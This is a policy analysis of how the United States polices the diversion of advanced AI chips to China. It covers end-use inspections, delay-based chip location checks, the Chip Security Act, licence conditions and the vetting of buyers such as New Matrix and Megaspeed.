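Tests would also take up officers' time. BIS rejected the inspector general's recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a numerical target would encourage officers to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets annual targets for checks. BIS's worry is reasonable, but it is a reason to count the machines officers test as well as the places they visit. Ten careful tests at a large server buyer are probably worth more than ten brief visits to look at labels.

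### Are checks useful even when they miss the goods?

Defenders of end-use checks can point out that a visit can reveal a problem even if officers never inspect the goods. In the ALX case, US officers in Singapore knew something was wrong without seeing any chips, because the customer wasn't at its address. A front company that exists only on paper is very vulnerable to this kind of visit.

Checks also make smuggling more expensive and produce evidence of it. The Super Micro defendants allegedly had to get thousands of replicas, rent space for them and involve more people in the deception. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun moving the stickers to prepare for the December inspection, and the images became part of the case against him.

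The case that end-use checks deter diversion is weaker. Someone who decides not to smuggle leaves no record, so nobody can count the schemes that checks prevented. Deception may also cost little compared with the profits. If replicas and storage had cost $10 million (an illustrative figure), that would be 0.4 per cent of Company-1's purchases. The defendants allegedly continued even though they knew that audits were coming.

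The results of checks are useful only if BIS acts on them. A bad result can warn officials about the next sale, but a company added to the watch list after 706 days has had almost two years to place more orders. The warning also comes too late for the original shipment, because BIS can't retrieve servers from China.

AI servers should nevertheless be easier to cover than most exports. BIS makes only about 1,800 visits a year for millions of shipments, but Company-1's $2.5 billion would amount to just 45 orders the size of the Houston one. There can't be many foreign buyers on that scale, and BIS could probably visit each several times a year. It would have to visit soon after delivery, because Company-1 allegedly diverted $510 million worth of servers in about three weeks, and the Commerce inspection took place seven months later.

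## Can chips prove where they are?

A trusted server can check a chip's location by timing a signal to the chip and back, because the travel time limits how far away the chip can be. The signal's round trip takes a fraction of a second, while an inspector may take months to reach a data centre in Malaysia. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this check as effective as an on-site inspection and far less intrusive.

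### How the check works

Advanced AI chips hold a unique secret key, which they can use to sign data. A signature is a code that only the holder of the key can produce but that others can verify. The check has three steps:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number and returns it.
3. The server verifies the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

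The number is new each time, so nobody can record the answer in advance. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the greatest possible distance is

$$d_{\max} = \frac{200 \times t}{2}\ \text{km}$$

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km. The true distance will be shorter, because *t* includes the time the chip spends signing. However, radio signals, and laser signals between satellites, travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious operator would allow for 1,500 km.

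The check can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, because a slow reply might come from China or from the building next door over a congested network. For a chip sold to Malaysia, the check should therefore test whether the chip is close to Kuala Lumpur.

A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to relay each challenge to the chip in Shenzhen. But Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so the round trip would add at least 25 milliseconds over fibre, and the reply would exceed a 10-millisecond limit.

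### Why borders are difficult

Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so an estimate of a chip's location there can be imprecise and still rule out China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to reply to a server in the city within about 1.5 milliseconds to show that it wasn't in China.

Real networks are often slower than that. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that indirect routes and congestion distort the relationship between delay and distance. If they add 4 milliseconds (an illustrative figure) to the reply of a chip 20 km from the server, the round trip takes 4.2 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 420 km. A circle of that radius around Kuala Lumpur doesn't reach China, but one around Hanoi includes Nanning, a large Chinese city about 320 km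 away. Kondi's trade data included shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, so smugglers already use this route.

The server can send many challenges and keep the fastest reply, which removes most of the delay caused by congestion but not the delay caused by a permanently indirect route. Using several servers also helps, because the chip must be within range of all of them. *Internet Location Verification* (2018) reports that research on short-range wireless devices recommends surrounding the device with at least three servers. A cheating chip can add delay to seem farther from one server, but to fake a position between several servers, it usually has to seem closer to another, which is much harder.

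BIS could also ask an owner to send a randomly chosen chip to the nearest US embassy within 24 to 48 hours, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest. This check doesn't depend on network speed, but it is also weak near borders, since a smuggler could drive a chip from Nanning to Hanoi in time.

### What has to hold for the check to work

If someone extracts a chip's key, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur can answer location checks in the chip's place, so the maker has to store the key where the owner can't copy it. The maker also has to stop the owner from reinstalling older software that lacks the check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judged that the H100's protection against such a rollback was probably not secure enough.

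The landmark servers must also be trustworthy. Avellar and Grunewald warn that anyone who controls one can falsify its measurements. Placing a server inside the customer's data centre would make the timing more precise but give a dishonest customer physical access to the server.

Smugglers could speed up a relay by leasing unused fibre with a more direct route. The signal still couldn't travel faster than light, so the relay would fail a 10-millisecond limit in Kuala Lumpur. But the choice of limit matters at least as much as the cryptography, because an operator who raised the limit to 40 milliseconds to avoid false alarms would let a fast relay from Shenzhen pass.

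Finally, the method works only when the chip is switched on and connected to a network. It cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, and a buyer in China can keep them offline. A missing reply must therefore count as a failure that the owner has to explain.

Some chips will stop replying for innocent reasons, such as hardware failure. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, so hardware failure would not adequately explain 1,000 missing replies in one month.

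There is little evidence from actual tests. Developers have demonstrated delay checks on H100s (Dorsey 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*), but Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary" and give no figure for its error. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the method as feasible within two to four years but relatively imprecise. An error of several hundred kilometres would be tolerable in Malaysia but would make the check nearly useless in northern Vietnam.

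### What Nvidia offers

Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and made it generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out its chips) outside the United States to use the tool. It said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a figure below the CNAS median estimate of chips smuggled to China in 2024.

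Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing a delay-based location check that uses Nvidia's servers and will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Such a check is more demanding than software that displays where a customer's machines are, because it has to work even when the customer wants to falsify their location.

As announced, the new requirement would not apply to a front company that claims to want servers for its own use, because such a company is not a neocloud.

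*Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the policy as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. In March 2026, Nvidia's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the tracking that Congress was considering "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do such tracking, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

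### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with Foster as co-lead, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version (FDD Action, 2026). The Senate bill originally gave exporters 180 days to equip chips with location verification, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a looser version. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions:

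- **Verification:** Within a year of enactment, the commerce secretary must require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips exported to a foreign country, re-exported or transferred within one. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable.
- **Reporting:** Within the same year, the secretary must issue a rule requiring reports to BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including when there is evidence of tampering.
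- **Stronger mechanisms:** The secretary must assess further methods within two years, and may require them within two years after that.
- **Records:** The Commerce Department may keep a record of each exported chip's location and end user, but does not have to.

The committee's definition of a security mechanism includes periodic on-site audits, and the department chooses which mechanism to require, so the department could comply without requiring any chip to respond to a landmark server. Newsroom America also lists company attestations among the options. An attestation alone would add little, because diversion already relies on false statements by buyers.

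Rehman makes a fair point that "periodic" inspections need not be random, and also objects that the deadlines are too long.

Supporters have tried to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill would include it. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiations over the Chip Security Act were continuing in mid-November, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

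### Objections and replies

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that mandatory location verification would create new vulnerabilities in American chips, which could also harm allies that rely on them. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that chips already transmit data about temperature and power use, so adding location would require little technical change.

This reply is only partly convincing. Signing a random number exposes very little, and Avellar and Grunewald want the signing function to have only a limited interface with the rest of the chip. But the maker would have to install new software on a huge number of chips, and a flaw in the software could affect them all. A central register of chip locations would also be a tempting target for spies.

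Some industry groups worry that tracking would put off foreign buyers. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which companies that support the bill dispute this. Supporters say tracking would let the United States sell to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia without fear that the chips would be sent on to China. The November 2026 licence requirement for both countries strengthened their argument, because foreign buyers may prefer tracking to waiting for a licence. Congress would have to make that trade explicit, since the provisions Rehman quotes don't promise easier licensing in return for tracking.

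China's objections concern hidden controls. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American calls for chip tracking and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Publishing the software for outside inspection might reassure some customers, but probably not a government that also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

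Cost is a weaker objection. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that software development would cost under $1 million and a network of landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is the price of only about 540 chips in the Houston order. That figure excludes the staff needed to investigate missing replies, who could easily cost more if the limits are too strict.

Trade associations also want proof that the technology works at global scale before Congress requires it. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since only deployment could provide that proof. Starting with Malaysia and Singapore would be a reasonable compromise, because both are far from China and appear in several alleged smuggling schemes.

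### Locating a chip is different from disabling it

A location check produces a signed reply and a response time. The chip keeps working whatever the result, and officials decide how to respond. A remote shutdown feature would let someone stop the chip, so a stolen credential or faulty update could disrupt a hospital or bank that relies on it.

The debate often confuses tracking chips with disabling them, partly because some politicians want both. In May 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. In November 2026 he said he would propose requiring licences to operate advanced chips, with a system that would check the licence before a chip could connect. The Chip Security Act's verification and reporting duties do not require shutdown, but its provision for stronger mechanisms leaves room to suspect that later rules might.

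### Which forms of diversion would it reveal?

| Form of diversion | What a delay check would show |
|---|---|
| Dummy servers in a warehouse | No valid reply, because a dummy has no working chip to sign it |
| Relabelled chips on their way to China | Nothing until the connection deadline passes |
| Chips running offline in China | Missing replies |
| Chips moved from Hanoi to Nanning | Possibly nothing, if the network delay allows for both cities |
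| Chips resold to a front company in the same city | Nothing |
| Lawful chips rented to a barred customer | Nothing |

In the Super Micro case, a deadline for connecting servers could have revealed signs of the alleged diversion months earlier. If Company-1 had had 30 days to connect each server, replies from the servers allegedly diverted in late April would have been missing by about the end of May 2025. Commerce officials did not inspect until December, and BIS and Super Micro could have questioned later orders in the meantime.

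A barred customer who rents chips in Malaysia would defeat the method without tampering with anything. The chips would be where the exporter said, and their replies would contain no information about who was using them.

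## What can licence conditions prevent?

A licence can cover what a location check misses, because the government can set conditions on what the owner does after delivery. These conditions can require the owner to report its customers, screen them, admit auditors or keep the chips instead of reselling them.

### How a licence extends the seller's duties

When a sale needs no licence, the exporter files the shipping papers and nobody has to tell BIS what happens to the goods afterwards, though the EAR still forbid re-export to a barred buyer. A licence specifies the parties, the quantity and the permitted use, and BIS can add conditions that continue long after delivery. The licence holder must pass those conditions on in writing to the companies they apply to.

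Breaking a licence condition is a violation even if no chips have been moved. BIS can show from its own files that a required report never arrived, whereas proof of diversion may be in a warehouse in Shenzhen. ZTE lost access to American goods in 2018 for a comparable reason: it had lied about disciplining staff under its settlement.

US law allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations and civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. Suppose that a reseller earns 30 per cent on each diverted sale (an illustrative margin) and faces a fine of twice the sale's value. It loses money on average only if the authorities collect the fine on more than

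$$\frac{0.30}{2} = 15\%$$

of its sales. A front company with few assets, such as Hao Global in the Houston case, couldn't pay anyway. BIS could ask little-known buyers for a deposit in advance, much as it made ZTE put $400 million in escrow.

Each type of condition depends on different evidence:

| Condition | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | The buyer or exporter | A false report looks like a true one until someone checks it |
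| Audits | An auditor's visit | The buyer may prepare the site or influence the choice of auditor |
| Ban on resale | The buyer's records | A secret sale leaves no record, and the buyer may rent the chips out instead |
| Security standards | Inspections of the data centre | They keep thieves out but don't stop a dishonest owner |
| Volume cap | The maker's sales figures | It doesn't cover chips sold outside the licence |

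Reporting requirements and resale bans depend most on the buyer's honesty, while a volume cap depends on it least because the maker knows how many chips it has sold. In the MKS case, the named customer was not the real buyer, so any condition placed on that customer would have applied to the wrong company.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. The bureau justified this partly by citing Chinese companies that had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It also argued that some risk of theft or diversion remains even when an approved buyer is in an allied country. Officials would have weighed the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures the recipient had accepted.

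The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States' 18 closest partners, including Japan and Britain, faced few limits, while China and other arms-embargoed countries could expect to be refused licences. Most countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), fell in between. Each country in this middle group had a general allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

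Approved data-centre operators could build beyond the national allowance if they met security and reporting requirements. This arrangement extended a 2024 programme that let vetted data centres receive chips without a separate licence for every shipment. A global operator also had to keep no more than 7 per cent of its worldwide computing power in any one country of the middle group. BIS would have had a modest number of large companies to monitor, each of which would have risked losing a valuable approval if it broke the conditions.

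Smaller orders were a weak point. A buyer in the middle group could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without an ordinary licence. This was a sensible concession to universities and small firms, but a network that set up several front companies could have claimed the allowance for each one.

None of this was tested in practice. Companies had until May 2025 to comply, and BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster describes protests at the time from industry and US partners and allies. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule, including its controls on model weights, in November 2026.

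### Selling H200s to China

BIS had meanwhile made it easier to sell some chips directly to China. Since 15 January, its policy has been to consider each licence application for these chips on its merits instead of presuming it will refuse (Federal Register, 2026). The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

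Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm that the chips match the description in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in any party to the deal. It may test a sample, but it must choose the sample itself. Because of this testing, chips bound for China pass through the United States, where customs and Commerce Department inspectors can examine them, according to Tom's Hardware.

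Testing prevents a seller from shipping a more powerful chip under the H200's name. It can't show what happens to the chips after they leave, so the rule also covers the recipient. The application must describe the recipient's physical security and how the recipient will screen customers to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. It must also list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or whose ultimate parent is based in one of them.

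The customer list in a licence application may be of limited use for a large Chinese cloud company, since most of its customers will be Chinese and new ones will join after BIS has read it. American officials also need Chinese consent to visit, so they would depend heavily on the company to enforce a condition that its own government may dislike.

The volume cap is easier to enforce. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. At that limit, China and Macau would receive a third of the combined total. If a smuggler bought chips by claiming they were for use in the United States, those chips would count towards the American total and slightly raise the cap.

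By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. If all ten bought their full allowance, Nvidia would have to have shipped at least

$$\frac{10 \times 75{,}000}{0.5} = 1.5\text{ million}$$

H200s to American users to stay within the cap. The 750,000 chips would be more than five times the CNAS median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. Licensing decisions of this size could affect China's computing power more than all the smuggling cases in the courts.

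Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The conditions on recipients were therefore hardly used in their first six months.

The policy favours buyers inside China over their branches elsewhere. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for Chinese-owned companies outside China and for re-exports to China from third countries. This makes some sense as a defence against diversion, because it steers trade towards a direct route with US testing. But *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each Chinese company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. That requirement seems inconsistent with the January policy unless BIS is granting exceptions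 to its own presumption. It would also put large numbers of Chinese-owned chips in third countries.

### The empty office in Beijing

The companies that the Commerce Department approved in 2026 included New Matrix, a Chinese firm that would assemble H200s into servers. The New York Times visited its listed address, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, and found an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory didn't list the company, and the park's managers had no record of it (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026; also published in The Business Times as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms*, 2026).

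New Matrix was only 17 months old. Chinese corporate records link its owners to a private equity fund that the United States put on a trade blacklist in 2024. *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, identifies the fund as Wise Road. Two analysts who studied the records thought New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with the fund, but no government has confirmed this.

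An empty office doesn't prove diversion. Companies sometimes register at one address and work at another, and the Commerce Department may have seen evidence that reporters did not. The reporters also visited months after the approval, but they described a building without light fittings, so New Matrix probably had no working office there earlier in the year.

Both warning signs were available without secret intelligence. Anyone could look up the owners, and an embassy officer could have asked to see the site. BIS tells sellers to watch for links to listed companies, and New Matrix's ownership should have raised the same concern. BIS normally approves licences without a visit because it makes few pre-licence checks.

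The New Matrix case also shows a limit of conditions that apply after approval. A promise to screen customers or guard a building does little if officials cannot find the company that made it. The Business Times describes the approval as part of a pattern in which the department cleared Chinese companies with ties to restricted firms. If that is right, officials are judging applicants poorly, and adding licence conditions won't fix that.

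### Security terms in the Gulf

In the Gulf, the United States has negotiated terms with a few large buyers and their governments. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, in April 2024. G42, which had done business with Chinese technology firms, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Microsoft and G42 also signed an assurance agreement, drawn up in consultation with the American and Emirati governments, with commitments on security, export controls and customer screening.

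Microsoft and G42 told Reuters in 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties against G42 through arbitration in London. A private company would therefore police a partner in which it had a large investment. Microsoft has good reasons to do this properly, because it needs US licences for its other business, but it also stands to lose money if it exposes a breach.

The export licences give the US government more direct control. Microsoft said that in September 2025 it received permission to ship the UAE computing power equal to 60,400 A100s, after meeting cybersecurity and other national security requirements. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), this equals about 19,000 H100s. Two months later, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips, or their equivalent, each for G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain. The approvals were conditional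 on the companies meeting strict security and reporting requirements.

A state-backed company with a large site cannot disappear as easily as a trading firm in Dubai, and it will want permission for later generations of chips. Releasing chips in batches would let officials compare reports on one batch with inspectors' findings before approving the next. But the detailed terms and the compliance reports are mostly private, so outsiders cannot judge how well the arrangement works.

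### The five-country requirement

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil took effect on 19 November 2026. The commerce secretary may extend it to other countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

The requirement closes a gap that the alleged Los Angeles schemes relied on, where naming Singapore or Malaysia as the destination avoided review. An exporter must now submit the buyer's name before shipping, and BIS can visit the address. BIS can also attach any of the conditions in the table above, which it could not do when no licence was required. How much this achieves will depend on the officials reviewing the applications, who work for the department that approved New Matrix.

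*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) states that companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if BIS receives monthly reports. Morrison Foerster notes that the party sending the chips must file these reports. The exemption is reasonable for a company such as Microsoft, because BIS can easily reach its managers and assets.

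An American address is weaker evidence for a small firm. The front company in the Tampa case, Janford Realtor, was in Florida, and Hao Global was American too. A similar company could claim the exemption for servers going to a site in Malaysia. The monthly reports would help only if someone noticed that a real-estate firm was buying AI servers. BIS could reduce the risk by limiting the exemption to companies that already run data centres, or by inspecting first-time users.

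The four designs differ mainly in how they limit quantity and whose evidence they use:

| Design | Limit on quantity | Main evidence | Experience by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | National allowances, with more for approved operators | Operators' reports and security reviews | BIS never enforced it |
| H200 sales to China | Half the number shipped for US use | US laboratory tests, the maker's sales figures and the recipient's account of its customers | Very few deliveries by July; a doubtful approval |
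| Gulf terms | Set in each approval | Company reports and security reviews | Large approvals, but little public evidence on compliance |
| Five-country requirement | Left to individual licences | Applications, and monthly reports for exempt buyers | In force for about two weeks |

### What transit governments do

Malaysia introduced its own control in July 2025. Anyone exporting American high-performance AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, needs a permit and must give the authorities at least 30 days' notice. The government used a provision of its Strategic Trade Act that can cover goods not on the normal control list.

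Malaysia's permit requirement addresses the problem Malaysian police described in 2004, when they concluded that Scope had broken no domestic law. Customs officers can now stop a shipment under Malaysian law, without having to enforce an American one. Someone who labels chips as generic computer parts won't apply for a permit, but prosecutors can then charge them with a local offence. The permit applies when chips leave or cross the country, so it does not stop a Malaysian buyer from renting them to a Chinese customer.

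Singapore has relied more on fraud charges in the server cases. After the November announcement, it said it was reviewing the American requirement, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

The United States wants both governments to do more. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it could respond by restricting imports from them, requiring more licences or downgrading their standing under US export rules. It could also put individual foreign companies on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

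These threats are severe, but the department will find it hard to decide when a government is tolerating evasion. That is a matter of judgement, and both Malaysia and Singapore can point to recent action against it. The existing test for listing a company is easier to apply, because the department only has to establish that the host has blocked an end-use check for 60 days. Import restrictions would also raise costs for American customers. Action against particular companies seems more credible, because it costs the United States less and doesn't punish firms that weren't involved in the scheme.

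There is some doubt about who will make these decisions. BIS, unusually, announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the November rule. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) linked the rule's timing to pressure on the Commerce Department over reports that the department had ignored smuggling. Foreign governments may reasonably wonder whether enforcement will remain as strict once that pressure eases.

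### Do licences push buyers towards Chinese chips?

Critics argue that licensing burdens honest buyers and encourages them to choose Chinese suppliers, while smugglers carry on without a licence. BIS's estimate of the burden is tiny, but it counts only the time needed to fill in forms. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year under the January policy for China and an extra 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, although 100 applications would take 49.5 hours at its standard 29.7 minutes each.

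Waiting costs far more. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip per hour, a 90-day delay would cost the owner of 1,000 chips about $4.3 million. Uncertainty can stop orders altogether. In February 2026 Chinese customers were holding back H200 orders until they knew whether they would get licences and on what conditions, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (2026). The US State Department was still reviewing the sales almost two months after President Trump had approved them.

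The claim about Chinese suppliers is harder to prove. James reported in August that Chinese-made chips had already taken over much of the country's market. American delays probably helped, but so did Beijing, which told technology companies to wait and then controlled deliveries through its own import licences. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries stayed negligible even as more buyers obtained American licences. If American licensing had been the main obstacle, deliveries should have risen with the approvals.

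Evidence from third countries is more limited because BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule and the five-country requirement is new. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to deploy 3,000 AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and her office withdrew the statement the next day. Malaysia evidently had the option of using Chinese chips, but 3,000 would be a small fraction of the number in a large data centre. Chinese makers may be able to offer many more in a few years.

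The exemption for US-headquartered companies partly addresses the critics' concern, since a Malaysian customer who cannot wait for a licence may be able to rent American chips from an American cloud company in the same city. But the local data-centre firm still loses the customer, because an honest Malaysian operator has to apply and wait while its American competitor only has to file a monthly report. BIS could narrow this gap by giving faster approval to local operators with good inspection records, as the 2024 programme for vetted data centres was meant to do. Otherwise, American inspectors will need cooperation from the companies with the most reason to resent the requirement.

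## How well do sellers vet the companies they sell through?

Inspectors and licensing officers see only part of the chip trade, but someone at the maker or distributor agrees to every sale. Sellers need neither a licence nor a host government's consent to vet the companies they sell through, so their vetting can cover sales that BIS never reviews.

### What a seller can check

A thorough seller checks six things about a company that wants to buy or resell its chips. Most would have raised doubts in at least one of the cases already described:

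| Check | What the seller asks | Where the answer might have helped | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List screening | Is the company, its address or a manager on a US list? | Mayrow, once BIS had named it | A new company isn't on any list |
| Ownership | Who owns and controls it? | New Matrix, whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund | Company registers may not show the real owner |
| Ability to use the goods | Does it have the power, space or customers for this order? | Janford Realtor, a supposed real-estate firm | A reseller doesn't have to run the chips itself |
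| Site | Is there a working business at the address? | ALX's supposed customer in Singapore | A working business can still divert |
| Payment | Does the money come from the stated buyer? | ALX, which received money from Hong Kong and China | A seller sees only its own customer's payments |
| Later orders | Do the volumes still fit the business? | The MKS subsidiary in Shanghai | Fast growth can be genuine |

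List screening is by far the cheapest check, because software can compare a name with the lists in seconds. The other checks require people who can read a foreign company register or visit a building.

Who does the checking also matters. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, system integrators and cloud providers. Nvidia can vet a distributor carefully and still know nothing about the distributor's customers. A contract could require distributors to name every end user, but they have a commercial reason to resist, since Nvidia could then approach those customers directly.

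### Red flags for chip sales

In May 2025 BIS published guidance on the diversion of advanced chips. BIS said it was responding to schemes it had identified, and that the warning signs added to its general "Know Your Customer" list. Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted industry guidance on preventing diversion* notes that sellers should verify a customer's date of incorporation, ownership and data-centre capabilities. The main red flags follow from this:

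- The customer is new, or did not buy advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began.
- The seller cannot establish who will use the chips or where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.
- The data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space to run the chips.

A company's age alone is weak evidence of whether it is a front. An incorporation date shows only that the company was registered. OpenAI released ChatGPT nearly two months after the controls began, and many honest companies that rent out AI chips were founded in the boom that followed. Power supply is more useful evidence because a front company cannot easily fake it, and a seller can check it with the electricity company or the landlord.

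### Who owns the buyer?

A company's Entity List entry traditionally did not cover subsidiaries with different names. In September 2025, BIS's Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any company in which listed parties hold at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly. The rule adds their stakes together, so it would cover a trading firm if one listed company owned 30 per cent of it and another owned 25 per cent.

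The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. During the suspension, a listed owner is a red flag that the seller has to resolve, but the buyer does not count as listed because of its owner.

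The suspension matters less for advanced chips, because a company with a Chinese ultimate parent needs a licence whether or not BIS has listed the parent. According to BIS, the November 2026 rule on remote access also directs chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centres to check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. A 49 per cent shareholder who appoints the managers would fall outside the Affiliates Rule, but these checks should reveal them.

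A company's American ownership can also mislead sellers. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, relays a CBS News report that Nvidia was still selling its most advanced chips to companies that were nominally American but under Chinese control. Nvidia reportedly described them as "preferred" or "elite" partners. Other sellers may assume from these labels that Nvidia has already vetted the companies.

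### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power, mainly from data centres in Malaysia. It imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, more than any other company in Southeast Asia, according to the Bloomberg and New York Times reports that Kondi cites. The Commerce and Justice Departments gave the official chronology in November 2026:

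| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation into possible export-control violations |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officials check Megaspeed's site and interview its chief executive |
| After the check | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |

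As of 1 December 2026 there were no public charges, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Megaspeed says it follows all applicable rules, including US export controls. According to Crypto News Navigator, Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion, and that Megaspeed was owned and run entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders.

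Kondi's ownership study is less reassuring, describing a "web of ultimate beneficial owners" who may have ties to China. An ultimate beneficial owner is the person who ultimately profits from a company, sometimes through several layers of other companies. Senator Tom Cotton went further in October 2025, calling Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, which he described as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government (Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025)). Nvidia's statement could still be literally true, since a company can have no Chinese shareholders and yet have owners with Chinese ties. But a seller that checked only the shareholder register would not have learned who ultimately profits from the company, which matters more.

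Site visits also produced conflicting impressions. The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* followed up the addresses in Megaspeed's business listings. In Malaysia it found a data centre, a shopping mall and a run-down shop near Kuala Lumpur, and in Singapore an almost empty office. According to CryptoRank, Nvidia replied that it had visited several Megaspeed sites "yet again" that week and seen a "small commercial cloud".

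"Small" is hard to reconcile with $4.6 billion of imports. At an illustrative price of $300,000 for an eight-chip server that draws 10 kilowatts, the hardware would need

$$\frac{\$4.6\text{ billion}}{\$300{,}000} \times 10\text{ kW} \approx 153\text{ MW}$$

before cooling. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed's imports exceeded what its declared data-centre capacity could explain, as Tom's Hardware reported. There are innocent explanations for such a gap, such as servers waiting for a building to open, but a buyer should be able to document them. Nvidia's visitors would have needed to compare the servers they saw with everything Megaspeed had bought, including purchases through distributors.

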